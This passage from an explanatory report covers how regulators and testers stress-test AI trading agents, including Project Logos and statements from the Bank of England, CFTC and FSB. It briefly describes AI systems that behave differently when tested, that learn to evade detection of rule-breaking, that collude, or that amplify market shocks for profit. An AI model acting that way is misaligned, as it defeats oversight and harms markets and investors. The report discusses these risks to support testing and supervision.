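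Testers have to search for such failures. Hall describes an image classifier that mistook a panda for a gibbon after researchers made changes to the picture that were too small for a person to notice. He asks whether a tiny change in market prices could similarly switch a trading system from buying to selling. If so, a system that copes with price falls of 10%, 20% and 30% might still fail at 23%. Hall therefore wants testers to build stress scenarios with adversarial techniques, in which they or a second program search for the conditions that do the most harm.

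Hall also wants tests to show how a system responds to other traders, not only whether it stays solvent. His imagined system, Flo, profits by predicting other traders' orders. Flo might learn that unstable markets pay best and start to make shocks worse. This might not show on ordinary days, so testers would have to apply a shock and compare how far prices fall with and without Flo. They would also have to repeat the test regularly, because a system can forget earlier training and other learning programs can change its behaviour.

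Breeden refers to evidence that some AI models behave differently in testing than in real use, which could make results from even a very good simulator misleading. If a language-model agent can tell that the market is simulated, its 299 passes show only how it behaves when tested. Hall raises a related worry that a system might learn to avoid getting caught breaking rules instead of learning to follow them. Testers can make the simulation harder to recognise, for example by using live data feeds and normal account names. They can also compare the agent's orders in the simulation with those it places in a small live trial.

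### Testing many traders together

A firm can test its own system against imagined competitors, but it doesn't have the competitors' real programs. The Bank of England can study many firms' reactions together through an exercise called the system-wide exploratory scenario. Hall said in May 2024 that the first one was under way. Breeden describes such exercises as structured, multi-round stress simulations that focus on how market participants behave as they learn of one another's actions.

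The later rounds matter because plans that work separately can conflict. One fund may plan to raise cash by selling to a bank that also plans to sell. With learned systems, the exercise might start with a $5 fall in the price of oil and record the orders placed by 20 firms' programs. If each program sells 2,000 contracts, every firm may be within its own limits, but together they sell 40,000. If each 1,000 contracts sold lowers the price by 10 cents, the price falls by another $4, and the second round starts from that lower price.

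Programs would make this kind of exercise easier to repeat, because a program can respond to thousands of different shocks, while a firm's staff can work through only a few rounds. Firms would have to either let the supervisor run their systems or run the tests themselves and report the orders, and they might object to revealing profitable strategies. The results would also become outdated as firms retrained their models.

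Project Logos instead builds its own simulated market. BIS launched it in June 2026 with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language-model agents will act as portfolio managers, and researchers will compare their decisions with those of rule-based managers under the same conditions. The researchers will study how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time, and look for conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike.

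According to its poster, BIS's *Project Logos* also aims to examine how the agents amplify stress and to explore ways of changing their behaviour. It plans to produce a proof of concept and a report. BIS lists the project as ongoing and gives no results yet.

The comparison with rule-based managers should help show whether language models cause more herding than fixed rules already do. But portfolio managers divide money among assets, which is a different task from quoting prices or hedging an option. The published plans do not mention storage, futures delivery or margin calls, so even a reassuring result would leave the main commodity risks untested.

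### What regulators have said and done

Breeden argued in June 2026 that regulators need to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the behaviour of AI models, as well as whether each firm uses them well. She listed three subjects that simulations such as Logos could explore:

- whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough
- whether designers could build public policy goals into what the agents try to achieve
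- whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a collapse

She presented all three as questions for research, not as proposals for rules.

In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). If the Bank became concerned, it would tend to speak to the firms first and then to regulators. In November 2026 Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He had already raised the first two dangers in his 2024 speech. The warning was about what agents could do, so it is compatible with his 2025 statement that the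 Bank saw no systemic risk yet.

Two weeks later, the Financial Policy Committee wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had further shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, individually and in groups. The report's summary links these developments mainly to cyber and operational risks. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee also warned that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each worked as intended. It judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions is currently limited, and called for safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

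A survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, published in October, gives some idea of how much authority firms give their agents. Among the financial firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services in general, so they may include agents that handle insurance claims as well as agents that trade oil.

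In the United States, the CFTC held a forum on AI and agentic finance on 28 October. The agency said beforehand that the forum series would discuss how to promote responsible innovation while protecting market participants. One session was to cover the effects of advanced AI on trading, prices, risk management and oversight in derivatives markets. The agenda proposed no new rule or policy change, EconoTimes reported. Selig, the agency's chairman, has indicated that the CFTC may write rules for AI in trading and financial advice. WatersTechnology's headline, *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*, makes this sound more certain than the article does.

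Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, urged a CFTC committee to encourage the government to let AI companies release their newest models as soon as they can. He argued that this would reduce risks to markets, including hacking, John Lothian News reported. Newer models may well help firms find flaws in their software, but a trading firm that adopts each new model immediately will be using one that has never traded through a crisis.

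The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, has concentrated on how individual institutions manage AI. In June 2026 it proposed 12 sound practices and strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to refer to them (FSB, 2026). Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists their subjects, which include risk assessment, model selection, data, explainability, performance and human oversight.

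The consultation, which closed on 22 July, also asked for more case studies, particularly from nonbanks (FSB, 2026), which include hedge funds and specialist trading firms. The final version, again with 12 practices, came out in October (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pre-trade checks and kill switches under EU law | In force |
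| Pre-trade checks for US brokers with access to securities exchanges | In force |
| CFTC principles on electronic trading, which apply to exchanges | In force |
| Exchange halts and price limits | In force, but they differ between markets |
| FSB's 12 sound practices | Final, as guidance |
| New CFTC rules on AI in trading | Possible, according to the chairman |
| Market-wide guardrails for AI trading | Under study |
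| Public policy goals built into trading agents | Under study |

### Are the existing rules enough?

The measures in force are mostly technology-neutral, so they apply in the same way to a neural network and a rule-based algorithm. One argument for keeping them neutral is that the person in charge is already responsible. Hall considered whether regulators or exchanges should require firms to train AI systems on their rule books, as the AI company Anthropic trains models to follow a written "constitution". He was unsure this was necessary, because regulators already hold trading managers to the conduct rules. He added that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simple one is also responsible for any harm resulting from the difference.

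Neutral rules also last longer. A rule written for the Q-learning programs of 2020 might not have covered the language-model agents that retail investors use now. There are also too few real crises to establish that a model's failure rate is below 1%, so a limit that blocks oversized orders from any source is more dependable than a certificate that the model is safe.

Breeden replies that regulators must keep checking whether neutral rules remain sufficient. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said, and more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed. Her argument is strongest when many systems cause harm together, since a manager can be responsible for one firm's orders but can't know what every other firm's model will do. It gives less support to special rules on order size or price, because the existing checks don't depend on how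 a program reached its decision.

A market-wide stop for AI trading would be hard to design. If it halted only AI systems, it would also stop learned programs hedging options. If it halted everyone, it would be an ordinary circuit breaker with a new trigger, and could have the same magnet effect.

An exchange would also need to know which orders came from AI. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Knowing the underlying model would also help supervisors, because a thousand accounts at different brokers may look unrelated in the trading records even if the same language model controls them all.
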